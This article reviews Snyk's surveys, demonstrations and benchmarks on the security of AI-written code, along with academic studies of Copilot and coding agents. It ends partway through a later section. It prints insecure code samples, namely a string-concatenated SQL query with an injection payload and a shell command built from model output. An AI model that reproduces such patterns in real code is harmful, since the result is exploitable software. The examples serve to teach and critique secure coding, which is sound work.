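# Snyk's research and surveys on the security of AI-generated code

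## Snyk's business and the early studies of AI-written code

Snyk is a software security company based in Boston. It sells tools that help programmers find and fix vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. Since 2023 it has also published research on whether organisations can trust AI-written code. This research consists of surveys of developers and security staff, demonstrations with real coding tools and a benchmark published in 2026.

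Guy Podjarny, Danny Grander and Assaf Hefetz founded Snyk in 2015, working out of Tel Aviv and London. It remains private and had revenue of $309 million in 2025. Its products cover customers' own code, the open-source packages they build on and the cloud infrastructure they use.

In September 2020 Snyk agreed to buy DeepCode, a spin-off of the Swiss university ETH Zurich that used machine learning to look for flaws in code as programmers type it. In the post announcing the deal, *Accelerating developer first vision with DeepCode* (2020), Snyk said DeepCode scanned code 10 to 50 times as fast as the alternatives. By early 2021 Snyk was promoting the resulting scanner for customers' own code, Snyk Code, as easier for developers to use than older ones. Snyk's products still use the DeepCode engine. According to Real Python, a site for programmers, they include Agent Fix, which since May 2026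 has used language models to write repairs and tries again whenever a repair fails a new scan. Snyk therefore supplies AI-written code itself and checks that code with its own scanner.

Snyk has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells the kind of scanning its reports recommend. In the first of these reports, *AI Code, Security, and Trust* (2023), Snyk urges organisations to automate their security scans and links to the pages for its own scanners.

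### Scanners, SQL injection and coding assistants

Static analysis, or SAST (static application security testing), means scanning source code for vulnerabilities without running it. The scanner parses the code and looks for known bad patterns, such as text from a web form that reaches a database command unchecked. Snyk Code and GitHub's CodeQL both work this way. Software composition analysis (SCA) identifies the third-party packages in a program and checks them against lists of known vulnerabilities. It does not detect new mistakes in the program's own code, which static analysis is meant to find.

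SQL injection is the standard example of such a mistake. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and the attack works when a program pastes a user's input into a query and runs it as part of the command. Here are two ways of looking up a student by name in Python:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = %s", (name,))
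```

The upper line joins strings. If someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the condition becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true of every row, so the database returns the whole table. The lower line passes the name as a parameter, so the database treats it as a value and never as part of the command. Both lines return the same result for an ordinary name, so a programmer who checks only that the code works has no reason to prefer either.

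An AI coding assistant is a tool, such as GitHub's Copilot, that uses a language model to suggest or write code. For *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) built one modelled on Copilot. When the programmer stopped typing for 750 milliseconds, the editor sent up to 1,800 tokens of the code before the cursor to a model from OpenAI (a token is a chunk of text, about four characters on average). The model predicted a likely next token, added it to the text and repeated the process for at most 64 tokens. The suggestion appeared in grey, and the programmer could accept it or keep typing. An assistant's context is the surrounding code and open files it receives before making a suggestion.

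Nothing in this procedure selects for secure code. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues point out in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) that such a model produces the most likely completion, which need not be the best by any other measure. It learned what is likely from public code, which contains many old mistakes. For example, MD5 was once an accepted way to scramble passwords for storage. Cryptographers have since broken it, but it remains in unmaintained repositories, so the models kept suggesting it. In two of the paper's password tests, 35 of Copilot's 40 programs stored passwords insecurely, often with MD5.

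Cleaning up the training data would not solve the whole problem because, as Sandoval and colleagues note, the same line of code can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. For example, a command that writes text into a block of memory is harmless until the program releases that block, after which the same command is a vulnerability.

### Three academic studies

Snyk's 2023 report relies on two university studies of these early assistants. Both tested models that are now several generations old, so they matter here as history and as the evidence available to Snyk at the time.

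Pearce and colleagues, most of them at New York University, tested Copilot in the summer of 2021, while it was still in preview. They started from a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses compiled by the American non-profit MITRE, kept the 18 that they could judge from a short piece of code, and wrote three unfinished programs for each, 54 in all. Copilot supplied up to 25 completions per program. The researchers discarded those that would not compile and checked the rest only for the weakness that the program was written to test, with CodeQL where possible and otherwise by hand. They also tested 17 variations on a single SQL prompt, to see the effect of wording and surrounding code, and 18 scenarios in Verilog, a language for designing chips.

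About 40% of the 1,689 programs generated from the 89 scenarios were vulnerable. In the main set, the rate was 50% for C and 38% for Python. SQL injection appeared in 33 of the 57 programs that could have contained it, while cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page, appeared in 12 of 63.

The 40% rate applies to hard cases, because Pearce and colleagues designed each scenario so that a naive working answer could contain the flaw. They acknowledge that real code is messier and gives the model more context. Sandoval and colleagues cite another test, by Siddiq and others, in which Copilot produced certain weaknesses in only around 2% of its answers to a standard set of general programming exercises. That test used a different scanner, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests how much the rate depends on the choice of prompts. Pearce and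 colleagues also had no human comparison group, and programmers given the same scenarios might have done as badly.

Their counting rules, on the other hand, probably lowered the figure. They checked for only one weakness per scenario, and they passed code that built a dangerous query but did not run it.

Copilot also improved in newer versions. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023), a replication in Python, found that the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), an interview study of how professionals use these tools.

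*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), a Stanford study, examined how people write code with a model's help, rather than what the model writes alone. It analysed the work of 47 participants, 33 with an assistant and 14 without. Two thirds were undergraduates, and only 15% wrote code professionally. The assistant ran on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, and participants queried it in a panel beside their code and copied over what they wanted. Everyone could use the web and had up to two hours. The researchers set six short tasks but dropped one because its wording was too vague. The table gives the share of fully secure answers for the other five.

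| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a key (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted directory only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to an SQL table (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The group with the assistant did worse on four tasks. Perry and colleagues call the results on the C task mixed, with no large difference in security.

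The study is remembered for finding that, on every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Within the AI group, those who had written insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who had written secure code. On the file-directory task, the average trust score was 4.0 for those with insecure code and 1.5 for those with secure code.

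The statistics are weaker than the paper's summary, which calls the AI group's code "significantly less secure". For SQL injection, Perry and colleagues report in their text that 36% of the AI group's answers had the flaw, compared with 7% of the control group's. They give p = 0.041, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in a hundred. Their results table has 21% for the control group, and the control group's answers add up to roughly 100% only with that figure. The control group had 14 people, so 7% is one person and 21% is three. With three, chance could easily produce the gap (p of about 0.3).

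When the researchers pooled all five tasks and controlled for participants' experience, the effect of having an assistant had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. When they analyzed each task separately, the assistant had no significant effect after they corrected for multiple tests. Four of the five tasks pointed the same way, which is still evidence of an effect, but one side of the comparison had only 14 people, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

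Sandoval and colleagues, also at New York University, had by then reached a more reassuring result. Their 58 participants, nearly all students, had two weeks to complete eleven C functions for a shopping list stored in memory as a linked list, a chain of records in which each points to the next. Half had an assistant running on code-cushman-001, a weaker model than the one used at Stanford. Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing who had used the assistant, and marked the flaws by hand. They had tried CodeQL, a static analysis tool, but it raised too many false alarms and missed too many flaws.

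The researchers used a statistical test from medicine, where a trial may need to show that a treatment's side effects are tolerable. They set a margin of 10% in advance and tested whether they could rule out a rate of severe flaws per line of code more than 1.1 times that of the control group. They could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result fell just short of significance for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The 10% is therefore a limit the researchers chose, but *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* presents it as a measured increase, reporting that the assistant "causes only 10% more security bugs".

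The students who used an AI assistant had fewer severe flaws per line of code than the control group, but slightly more per compiling function (2.21 against 2.09) because they also wrote longer programs. Both differences are small. The assisted students typed about 60% of their code themselves, and that portion contained 63% of their flaws, so the model's suggestions were roughly as faulty as the students' own work.

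NYU's *Using AI-assisted code may not be risky business* (2022) presented this result as a reversal of the Copilot study, which involved some of the same researchers. The result conflicts less with the Stanford study than the headlines suggest. The Stanford tasks that went badly required knowing a particular fact: which cryptographic library is safe, that a file path can contain a disguised link to somewhere else, or that a query needs parameters. A student without an assistant might have come across the fact while searching the web, and Perry and colleagues suspect that those with one searched less. The flaws in the C project were mostly memory-handling mistakes, such as a missing check or a buffer that was too short, which students make with or without help. Neither study found a clear effect on C, the one area they both tested. The harm from these early assistants seems to have depended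 on the kind of task, though differences in model, time allowed and interface could also explain the results.

Snyk's *AI Code, Security, and Trust* cites Pearce and colleagues and Perry and colleagues as showing that assistants "consistently made insecure suggestions" and that people who relied on them wrote less secure code. It does not cite Sandoval and colleagues, whose paper had been public for more than a year. Its chart of the Stanford results leaves out one of the five tasks, the one in C. Both omissions make the academic evidence look more uniform than it was.

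### Snyk's publications, 2023 to 2026

These are the main items in Snyk's own research on AI-written code, with the dates on which they appeared:

- **28 November 2023.** *AI Code, Security, and Trust*, a survey of 537 software and security staff. The date comes from SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals overreliance on AI coding tools among developers despite security concerns* (2023).
- **22 February 2024.** A demonstration by Degges (2024), in *Copilot amplifies insecure codebases by replicating vulnerabilities in your projects*, of how Copilot can copy flaws from the code around it.
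- **By 4 June 2024.** Snyk's *Secure adoption in the GenAI era*, a survey of over 400 executives, developers and members of AppSec teams, the staff responsible for the security of an organisation's own software. BetaNews' *Executives keen to adopt AI coding tools* (2024) covered it on that day.
- **June 2026.** A benchmark by Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, which measures whether language models find the same vulnerabilities when they scan the same JavaScript code five times. A successor, VulnBench 2.0, followed in October with *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026).

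## Snyk's surveys of developers and security staff

Snyk's surveys record what people who work in software believe about AI-written code. None of the surveys involved testing code. The most detailed is the 2023 AI Code Security Report, titled *AI Code, Security, and Trust*.

### The 2023 AI Code Security Report

Snyk ran the survey in October 2023, according to *The AI Security Report*, an episode of the Snyk-sponsored podcast The Secure Developer. Snyk co-founder Guy Podjarny and his co-host Simon Maple discussed the results in the episode. The survey had 30 questions and 537 respondents, of whom 45.3% were in the United States, 30.9% in the United Kingdom and 23.6% in Canada. Nearly half (48.6%) worked at companies with 500 employees or fewer, and 12.8% at companies with more than 5,000.

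Many respondents were managers. Respondents could select more than one job title, and 42.1% selected developer management, 37.6% developer, 30.9% IT management and 30.7% security management. Snyk often presents the answers as the views of "developers", although most respondents did not select that title, and it does not break the answers down by job.

Nearly all respondents (96%) said their teams used AI tools, and more than half of those teams used them most or all of the time. Most respondents (71.7%) said the tools made them more productive. ChatGPT was the most common (70.3%), followed by Amazon's CodeWhisperer (47.4%) and GitHub Copilot (43.7%). The table gives the answers most relevant to Snyk's argument.

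| What Snyk asked | Answers |
|---|---|
| How often respondents met issues due to code suggested by an AI tool | Frequently 20.5%, sometimes 35.9%, rarely 34.6%, never 5.8%, not sure 3.2% |
| How they rated the security of AI code fix suggestions | Excellent 30%, good 45.4%, fair 19.6%, poor 3% |
| How often developers in their organisation bypassed security policies to use AI tools | All the time 23.1%, most of the time 31.8%, some of the time 25%, rarely 12.7%, never 7.4% |
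| How concerned they were about the broader security implications of the tools | Very 37.1%, somewhat 49.9%, not concerned 13% |
| Whether their AppSec team was struggling to adapt to the speed of development with AI | Significantly 20.5%, moderately 38.2%, coping well 35%, not affected 6.3% |

Snyk also reports that 75.8% of respondents called AI code more secure than human code, but it does not print the question or the other answers to it. On the podcast, Maple first described the question as a comparison with the code respondents would write themselves, then gave the result as a comparison with human code in general. The difference matters because someone can think an assistant writes more secure code than the average programmer and still trust their own code more. Podjarny wondered how many people would have rated AI code above their own.

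### What the answers support

Snyk's main finding is that 56.4% of respondents commonly encountered security issues in AI suggestions, but the question asked only about "issues", which could include a function that crashes or a call to a library that does not exist. The figure is the sum of "frequently" and "sometimes" in the first row of the table. People answering a survey about security may well have had security in mind, but the share who regularly encountered vulnerabilities could be a good deal lower than 56.4%.

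In its summary, Snyk gives a higher figure of 91.6% for respondents who said AI tools generated insecure code "at least some of the time". Those answers add up to 91.0% in the table. The difference is trivial, but the more important problem is that the figure exceeds 90% only because Snyk includes the 34.6% who said "rarely". Snyk also again treats every issue as a security issue.

The figures on scanning have a similar problem. According to Snyk's summary, less than 10% of respondents had automated the majority of their security checks. The underlying figure is 9.7%, but it covers only teams that had automated about three quarters of their scans or more, which leaves out a team that had automated 60%. On The Secure Developer, Maple said that most respondents had automated less than half of their scanning, so the share who had automated the majority is between 9.7% and 50%. Snyk's heading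 for this result is even less precise, describing the 10% as those who "scan most code". The question was about how much of a team's scanning ran automatically, so a team that scans its whole codebase before each release but starts every scan by hand would score zero.

On the report's cover, Snyk also claims that few organisations had changed their processes because of AI. Inside, it writes that most respondents' teams had made at least one change to their security practices, with an average of about one. That may be too little, but it is more than the cover suggests. The most common change was more frequent security scans, which 18.4% of respondents reported.

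The bypassing figure, 79.9%, includes everyone who answered "some of the time" or more. Snyk asked respondents about developers in their organisation, not about their own conduct, so the figure is not the share of developers who break the rules. A manager who knew of one colleague using ChatGPT against company policy could truthfully have answered "some of the time". The five answers also add up to 100%, so the results have no separate category for people who did not know or whose employer had no such policy.

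It is also unclear which policies respondents had in mind. Podjarny suspected that most meant data security rules, which forbid staff to use outside tools because company code might leak, and that only a minority meant rules about checking AI-generated code. If he is right, the result is mostly about confidentiality and has little bearing on whether AI-generated code is safe.

Only 24.8% of respondents said they used software composition analysis (SCA) to check the open source packages that AI tools suggested. This figure may understate how many of those packages were scanned. In a separate Snyk survey, reported in *The state of open source* (2024), 69.7% of respondents said their organisation used SCA. SCA tools normally check every package in a project, whether a person or an assistant proposed it, so respondents whose company ran one in the background might not have listed it as a check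 on AI suggestions.

The figure on AppSec teams is probably the hardest to interpret. Snyk takes it to mean that 58.7% of these teams were struggling to keep up, but it has no figure from before AI coding tools arrived. It acknowledges that such teams often struggled then too. Podjarny thought a survey about cloud or container security would have drawn similar complaints when those technologies were new.

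Snyk also warns of a feedback loop. It writes that coding assistants improve through reinforcement learning, a method in which a system adjusts itself according to rewards. According to Snyk, when users accept an insecure package, the assistant becomes more likely to treat that package as secure and suggest it again. Snyk gives no data for this and does not name an assistant that learns this way. The loop is possible, but it would require a vendor to use users' acceptances as a training reward, with no separate check on security. Snyk's survey of users' habits could not have detected whether any vendor did this.

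### Whether the answers contradict each other

Most respondents said that AI-generated code caused issues at least sometimes, and most were worried about its security, yet most also thought it more secure than human-written code. Snyk calls this "cognitive dissonance" and suggests herd mentality as a cause, in which developers see everyone else using the tools and conclude that the tools must be trustworthy.

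The beliefs are compatible, however. If a team's programmers left ten vulnerabilities in every thousand lines and its AI assistant left eight, someone on the team would keep finding vulnerabilities in the assistant's code and still be right to call it more secure. DevClass made a similar point when the report came out, writing that the preference for AI code "might not seem surprising" given how many mistakes humans make. Podjarny conceded on the podcast that AI code can be a little more secure than human code and still have a fair number of vulnerabilities.

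Podjarny also gave a good reason for someone who trusts AI code to worry about its volume. If a team with an assistant makes half as many mistakes per line but produces ten times as much code, it has five times as many vulnerabilities. A respondent who reasoned this way could consistently belong to both the 75.8% who preferred AI code and the 87% who were concerned.

Snyk does not report how many people gave any particular combination of answers. The 75.8% who preferred AI code and the 56.4% who sometimes or frequently met issues with it add up to 132.2%, so between 32.2% and 56.4% of respondents must belong to both groups. Snyk also contrasts the 56.4% with the 75.4% who rated the security of AI "code fix suggestions" as good or excellent, but an assistant could be better at fixing existing code than at writing new code, or the reverse.

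Snyk's survey measured respondents' beliefs but did not compare them with their code, so it cannot show that they were overconfident. Perry and colleagues made that comparison at Stanford, on a small scale and mostly with students, and Snyk writes that its own results mirror theirs. Respondents may have been wrong about AI code in October 2023, but the survey doesn't show that, and the academic comparisons with human programmers at the time were mixed.

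### Sampling error and recruitment

If Snyk had drawn its 537 respondents at random from everyone in the field, the usual 95% margin of error for the 56.4% figure would be

1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436 / 537) ≈ 0.042,

or about four percentage points either way. The true share would then probably lie between 52% and 61%, which is precise enough for Snyk's purposes.

That calculation covers only random sampling error. It does not account for a sample that differs systematically from the people it is meant to represent, and Snyk does not disclose how it found its respondents. Both podcast hosts raised this problem. Maple said one would expect most people who take a survey about AI to be interested in AI already, and Podjarny said he thought of selection bias as soon as he saw the 96% adoption figure.

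A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 70% of all teams used AI tools, and that people on those teams were ten times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else. For every 70 answers from users there would be 3 from non-users, and the survey would report 96% adoption. A larger sample recruited in the same way would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. Nobody outside Snyk can tell whether the real bias was anything like this, or which way it skewed the answers on security. Maple's own advice was to treat the results as one data point among others, which seems right.

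### The 2024 readiness report

*Secure Adoption in the GenAI Era*, from June 2024, compares three groups: executives (chief technology officers and chief information security officers), AppSec and security staff, and developers and engineers. This is an improvement on the 2023 survey, which grouped all respondents together. Of the 406 respondents, 63.3% rated the security of AI-generated code as good or excellent, 30.8% as OK and 5.9% as bad.

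The groups differed most over risk. Snyk found that 19.4% of executives considered AI coding tools "not risky at all", against 8.8% of developers and 4.1% of AppSec staff. Executives were also more likely to call their organisation "extremely ready" for the tools (40.3%, against 26% of AppSec staff and 22.4% of developers). AppSec staff were the most likely to call their organisation's AI security policies insufficient (30.1%, against 19% of developers).

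Snyk does not give the size of each group, which makes these gaps harder to judge. If the three groups were equal, each would have about 135 people, and about 26 executives would have seen no risk, compared with 5 or 6 AppSec staff. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap. Snyk also reports that 38.3% of AppSec staff and 29.8% of executives called the tools "very risky" or worse, but with groups of that size, chance could easily produce a gap of 8.5 points.

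The weakest comparison is Snyk's claim that AppSec staff were three times as likely as executives to rate AI-generated code as "bad". Only 5.9% of the whole sample, or about 24 people, gave that answer. If the three groups were the same size and AppSec staff were also twice as likely as developers to answer "bad", as Snyk reports, those 24 would be roughly 13 AppSec staff, 7 developers and 4 executives. If three more executives had answered "bad", the ratio of AppSec staff to executives would fall below two.

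Snyk attributes the differences to AppSec staff working closer to the code and seeing more of its flaws. That may be true, but their job is to look for risks, so they might rate any new tool more negatively. Snyk did not ask about another technology for comparison. It also found no significant difference in readiness between chief technology officers and chief information security officers, which it calls counterintuitive. If contact with security problems were the main cause, the security officers would probably be more cautious.

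Snyk's accounts of the survey disagree in several places. Snyk's *Secure AI tool adoption* (2024), a blog post from 4 June, gives 459 respondents instead of 406. Snyk was still collecting answers, which could explain the higher number, but 53 more people would almost certainly have changed the readiness percentages, and the post repeats those to the decimal point. In a press release from the same day, Snyk (2024) said that executives were five times as likely as developers to see no risk in the tools. By the report's figures, executives were about twice as likely as developers and five times as likely as AppSec staff to see no risk.

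The accounts of who took part differ more seriously. In the report, Snyk describes the sample as 406 IT professionals from around the world with certain job titles, and says it will keep collecting answers at online and offline events. Randall Degges, Snyk's head of developer relations, told ITOps Times that Snyk had surveyed about 400 organisations, none of them customers, and called them "random companies" with more than 1,000 employees. The report contains nothing about company size or excluding customers, and its figure is for people, not organisations. If Snyk found many of its respondents at events, they were not a statistically random sample of companies. Readers would reasonably give more weight to a survey of 400 large, unconnected firms than to one of 406 people of unknown origin.

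### The open source surveys

In a survey of 404 IT professionals for Snyk's 2023 State of Open Source Security report, 77% said AI tools improved code security, and 59% worried that the tools would introduce vulnerabilities inherited from the code they were trained on. This report is separate from the AI Code Security Report, and most of its questions concern open source packages and how organisations manage them.

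Snyk repeated many of the same questions a year later with 453 respondents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The share who said AI tools had improved their organisation's code security went from 76.5% to 77.9%, and 56.2% were concerned about AI introducing vulnerabilities. Snyk describes a slight rise in the first figure and a modest decline in concern. Neither change is large enough to distinguish from chance with samples of this size, even if they were random. The later survey's question about concern did not mention training data, so the "inherited" part may have been an interpretation added to the earlier result.

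In the same surveys, Snyk asked more directly how many vulnerabilities AI had introduced into respondents' code. In 2024, 5.5% said none, 30.5% very few, 43.4% a moderate amount and 12.8% a lot. Snyk nevertheless placed these results under a statement that respondents said AI "did not introduce vulnerabilities". The answers were fairly critical. They are again consistent with each other, since an organisation can find a moderate number of AI-made vulnerabilities and still judge its code more secure overall, for instance because the same tools help it find and repair older ones.

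### The turn to AI agents in 2026

By 2026 Snyk's research had moved from assistants that suggest code to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can run commands and use other software. Snyk's *The End of Human-Speed Security* draws on an online survey of 515 security specialists and managers in December 2025 and January 2026. All worked at organisations with at least 100 employees, 55% were in the United States, and Snyk weighted the results by the size of each country's economy. Snyk gave more detail about its methods than in 2023 but still did not explain how it recruited people.

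Most of the questions were about attacks and governance. Of the respondents, 69% were concerned about attackers automating their work with generative AI, 73% feared that agents would be used to steal data, and 97% wanted regulators to set minimum security standards for AI. Only 29% said their organisation had fully built AI-aware security checks into design, coding, testing and deployment. Snyk published no figure from this survey on how often AI-written code is flawed.

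The report also uses telemetry, data that Snyk's products collect automatically from customers' systems. Half of the security leaders believed that AI was already acting as a "quasi-autonomous agent" in their organisation, while Snyk found software frameworks for building agents in the telemetry from 20% of more than 500 customer environments. These figures need not conflict, because the two groups of organisations differ and a company can use an agent without building one. Snyk acknowledges that some of what the leaders reported was perception.

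Snyk publishes its telemetry in a separate series. Its *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) appeared in January and covers scans from late 2025. Volume II followed in August and covers 3,044 accounts and about 1.39 million code repositories. For both, Snyk's software searched customers' code for AI components and listed them in an "AI bill of materials". The components include models, datasets, agent frameworks and servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools and data. The counts show what organisations are building with AI, but not who or what wrote the surrounding code or whether that code has vulnerabilities.

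According to Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories*, 1,004 of the 3,044 accounts (33%) had an agent framework, an MCP server or both, up from 28.4% in the first volume. Of these, 505 had both. In the press release for Volume II, *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026), Snyk says the share of organisations with both had "nearly doubled" since January. The share rose from 10.1% to 16.6%, an increase of about two thirds.

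Even the change in the adoption rate may not be a trend. Between the two volumes, the average number of models per repository fell from 0.24 to 0.080, and the average for all AI components fell from 0.68 to 0.241. Companies are unlikely to have removed two thirds of their AI in half a year. More likely, the larger sample included different customers with many more ordinary repositories, or Snyk changed how it counted. Either could also have changed the adoption rate.

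The press release's title goes beyond the data in another way. Models make up about a third of the AI components that Snyk detected, and Snyk concludes from this that security teams cannot see the other two thirds. The scans did not measure what security teams know, so the conclusion depends on Snyk's assumption that most teams keep a list of only their models. Snyk sells a product, Evo, for finding the other components.

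Another 2026 Snyk publication, *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain*, uses telemetry from nearly 10,000 developer environments. It reports that 1 in 12 developers had a security problem that Snyk rated high or critical. These problems were in the agent tools on developers' machines, not in code that the agents wrote.

When the 2023 results came out, Podjarny spoke of repeating the survey in about a year to track the trend. Snyk listed no later edition of the AI Code Security Report among its publications in October 2026, and its other reports since then do not repeat the 2023 questions. The figures of 56.4% who encountered issues and 75.8% who preferred AI code therefore come from a single survey in October 2023 and concern the code completion tools of that time.

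## Snyk's demonstrations and its 2026 benchmark

Besides its surveys, Snyk has published hands-on work with AI tools. Two 2024 blog posts include examples of GitHub Copilot suggesting vulnerable code. Its June 2026 benchmark is about finding vulnerabilities in existing code.

### The Copilot demonstration

In February 2024 Degges showed how Copilot can copy a vulnerability from one file into another. The example was a Java project with a database of products. Degges asked Copilot for a query to match a user's input with a product's name or description, and Copilot suggested a safe one with a named parameter. Degges then put a vulnerable query in a neighbouring tab of the editor and made the same request again. This time Copilot built the query by joining strings, which left it open to SQL injection. These are the relevant parts of the two suggestions:

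```
LOWER(p.description) like  OR lower(p.productName) like :input
lower(description) like '%" + lowerInput + "%'
```

In the upper line, `:input` is the named parameter. The query is missing another after the first `like`, so it would fail as printed. Degges calls it good code and does not mention the omission, which may be a copying error.

Copilot can copy from another tab because it sends parts of open files to the model. GitHub (2023) explained that Copilot searches the open files for code similar to the code around the cursor and adds the matches to the prompt, the text that the model receives. The models of the time could process about 6,000 characters. GitHub's engineers found that a very low similarity threshold worked best, and that even a poor match was better than none. They judged this by how often programmers accepted suggestions, which rose by a relative 5%, and did not report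 any effect on security. According to GitHub's guide *Understanding Copilot Context*, which was online in May 2026, Copilot can still draw on every open tab.

The model then predicts a likely continuation of the whole prompt. In the public code it learned from, a project that builds one query by joining strings probably builds others the same way, since the same people wrote them. A vulnerable query in the prompt therefore makes another one more likely, and a safe query should have the opposite effect.

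The post shows only one suggestion before the change and one after it, and Degges does not say how many times Copilot received each request. Copilot's suggestions vary, so the difference could be due to chance. In a similar test by Pearce and colleagues, 24% of Copilot's completions of an SQL prompt were vulnerable. At that rate, someone who asked twice without changing anything would get a safe answer followed by a vulnerable one about 18% of the time (0.76 × 0.24). The second suggestion does look copied from the vulnerable query, since it switches to a different query language and uses a variable, `lowerInput`, that is absent from the first suggestion, but Degges does not print that query for comparison.

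Degges also writes that the project contained many vulnerabilities, yet Copilot's first suggestion used a parameter. This suggests that a flaw in a codebase affects Copilot's suggestions only if it reaches the model's context.

GitHub did not dispute the result. In a statement printed in TechTarget's *GitHub Copilot replicating vulnerabilities, insecure code*, a spokesperson said Copilot had an AI-based filter that blocked common insecure patterns, including SQL injection, but that GitHub could not guarantee bug-free suggestions. The spokesperson also said GitHub's experiments had shown Copilot's code to be at least as good as the average developer's, and advised customers to check it as they would their own engineers' work. Degges's second query contains the kind of flaw the filter targets, but he does not say whether the filter missed it or was not running.

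### Controlled tests of the same claim

Pearce and colleagues ran a more careful version of this test in 2021. They asked Copilot to complete a Python function that removes an email address from a subscription database, and changed one thing in the file at a time. Adding a second database function had by far the largest effect.

| What the file contained | Vulnerable completions |
|---|---|
| The original prompt | 6 of 25 |
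| The prompt and a separate safe SQL function | 0 of 18 |
| The prompt and a separate vulnerable SQL function | 17 of 18 |

A difference between 0 and 17 out of 18 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. With other changes, such as misspelling words or naming a different author, 16% to 57% of completions were vulnerable. Asking for the code "in a secure manner" did not help (10 of 25 completions were vulnerable). The added function was in the same file, so the experiment did not test code in neighbouring tabs, but the model receives the example as part of its prompt in both cases.

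In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) tested whether Copilot repeats known human mistakes. They took 153 vulnerabilities from real C and C++ projects, cut each file off just before the flaw and recorded Copilot's suggestion. They prepared the files in a different editor so that Copilot could not pick up the answers from open tabs. Copilot repeated the human mistake in 51 cases (33%), wrote the eventual fix in 39 (25%) and wrote something else in 63.

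The design of Asare and colleagues' study cannot support their conclusion that Copilot is not as bad as human developers. They chose only cases in which a person had written a vulnerability, so the human failure rate had to be 100%. Another programmer given the same files would probably have avoided some of the mistakes too. The researchers also did not check the 63 other suggestions for new flaws. The study does show that Copilot often avoided a mistake in the same file where a person had made it. The researchers never gave Copilot a safer version of the same file, so they could not measure how much the surrounding code mattered.

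Results from experiments with newer models differ on the size of the effect. *SoK* (2025), a review of security in AI coding that includes new experiments, found no significant effect. It gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either the vulnerable or the patched version of 200 C and C++ functions. Giving them the vulnerable version raised the rate of vulnerabilities by only 1.0% to 5.5%.

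On average, a model reproduced 47.8 vulnerabilities only when it received the vulnerable version and 31.2 only when it received the patched one. *SoK* calls this symmetrical, but it leans towards copying. A split of 48 to 31 could be chance for a single model (p of about 0.07), but this is the average of six. The statistical test in *SoK* also ignores that both groups used the same functions, which makes it less likely to detect a difference. The two versions may also have differed little, because a patch in C often adds only a single check.

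Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to Degges's in *A.S.E 2.0*, with a proper control. They built 145 tasks from known vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, they removed a section of code and asked a model to rewrite it, without mentioning security. They then tested the new code with functional tests and a working attack. In 74 of the tasks, the project contained other code with the same weakness.

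When the researchers added one such insecure example to the context, the share of code that worked but was open to attack rose by 6.3 percentage points, even though the context also included the project's own safeguard, such as a function that checks permissions. Irrelevant code of the same length raised the share by only 0.6 points, so the example's content caused most of the increase.

Good examples in the context also helped. One task was to write code that reads the dimensions of a GIF image, where a width of zero would cause an error that an attacker could exploit. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never included a check for zero dimensions when given any of four kinds of context that lacked one. When the context included the project's code for another image format, which rejected zero dimensions, the model added the check every time.

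Coding agents choose much of their own context by searching a project, and they search mostly for information about functionality. Yu and colleagues tested the agents Claude Code and SWE-agent, which found the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. When the project contained an insecure example, the agents found it in 43% to 51% of runs. They produced working but exploitable code in 61.6% of runs after encountering an insecure example, compared with 48.4% of other runs. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment above, because tasks in which agents tend to find insecure examples may also be harder.

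*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports larger effects in some settings. Agents produced less secure work when the surrounding code was insecure, with an average gap of 7.8% for web back ends and 35.4% for C and C++ projects. Telling agents to be careful about existing code narrowed the gap, but partly because they then benefited less from good examples. A general reminder about security improved the results but did not eliminate the gap.

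Degges's main claim has therefore held up, though the effect in recent tests is usually much smaller than a single before-and-after pair suggests. Degges's explanation, that coding assistants cannot judge code because they do not understand it, has held up less well. According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, agents identified the flaw in at least 64.2% of cases and still wrote the vulnerable pattern. When asked separately, they gave the existing code style as a main reason, so better knowledge of security would not fix the problem on its own.

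Degges also compares the problem to the "broken windows" theory of crime, in which visible disorder encourages more disorder. According to Snyk's data, the average commercial project has 40 vulnerabilities in its own code, and Degges argues that fixing them will prevent new ones. The experiments support this for flaws that reach the model's context. None of them tracked a project over time, so they don't show whether vulnerabilities accumulate.

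### Tal's three cases

*How to mitigate security issues in GenAI code and LLM integrations* (Tal, 2024) presents three vulnerabilities that Snyk Code can catch. Only the first is in AI-written code.

It concerns a Python application that asks a language model for recipes and then passes the name of the first one to a script. Tal described the step in a comment, and Copilot suggested this:

```python
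os.system("bash recipesList.sh {}".format(first_recipe['name']))
```

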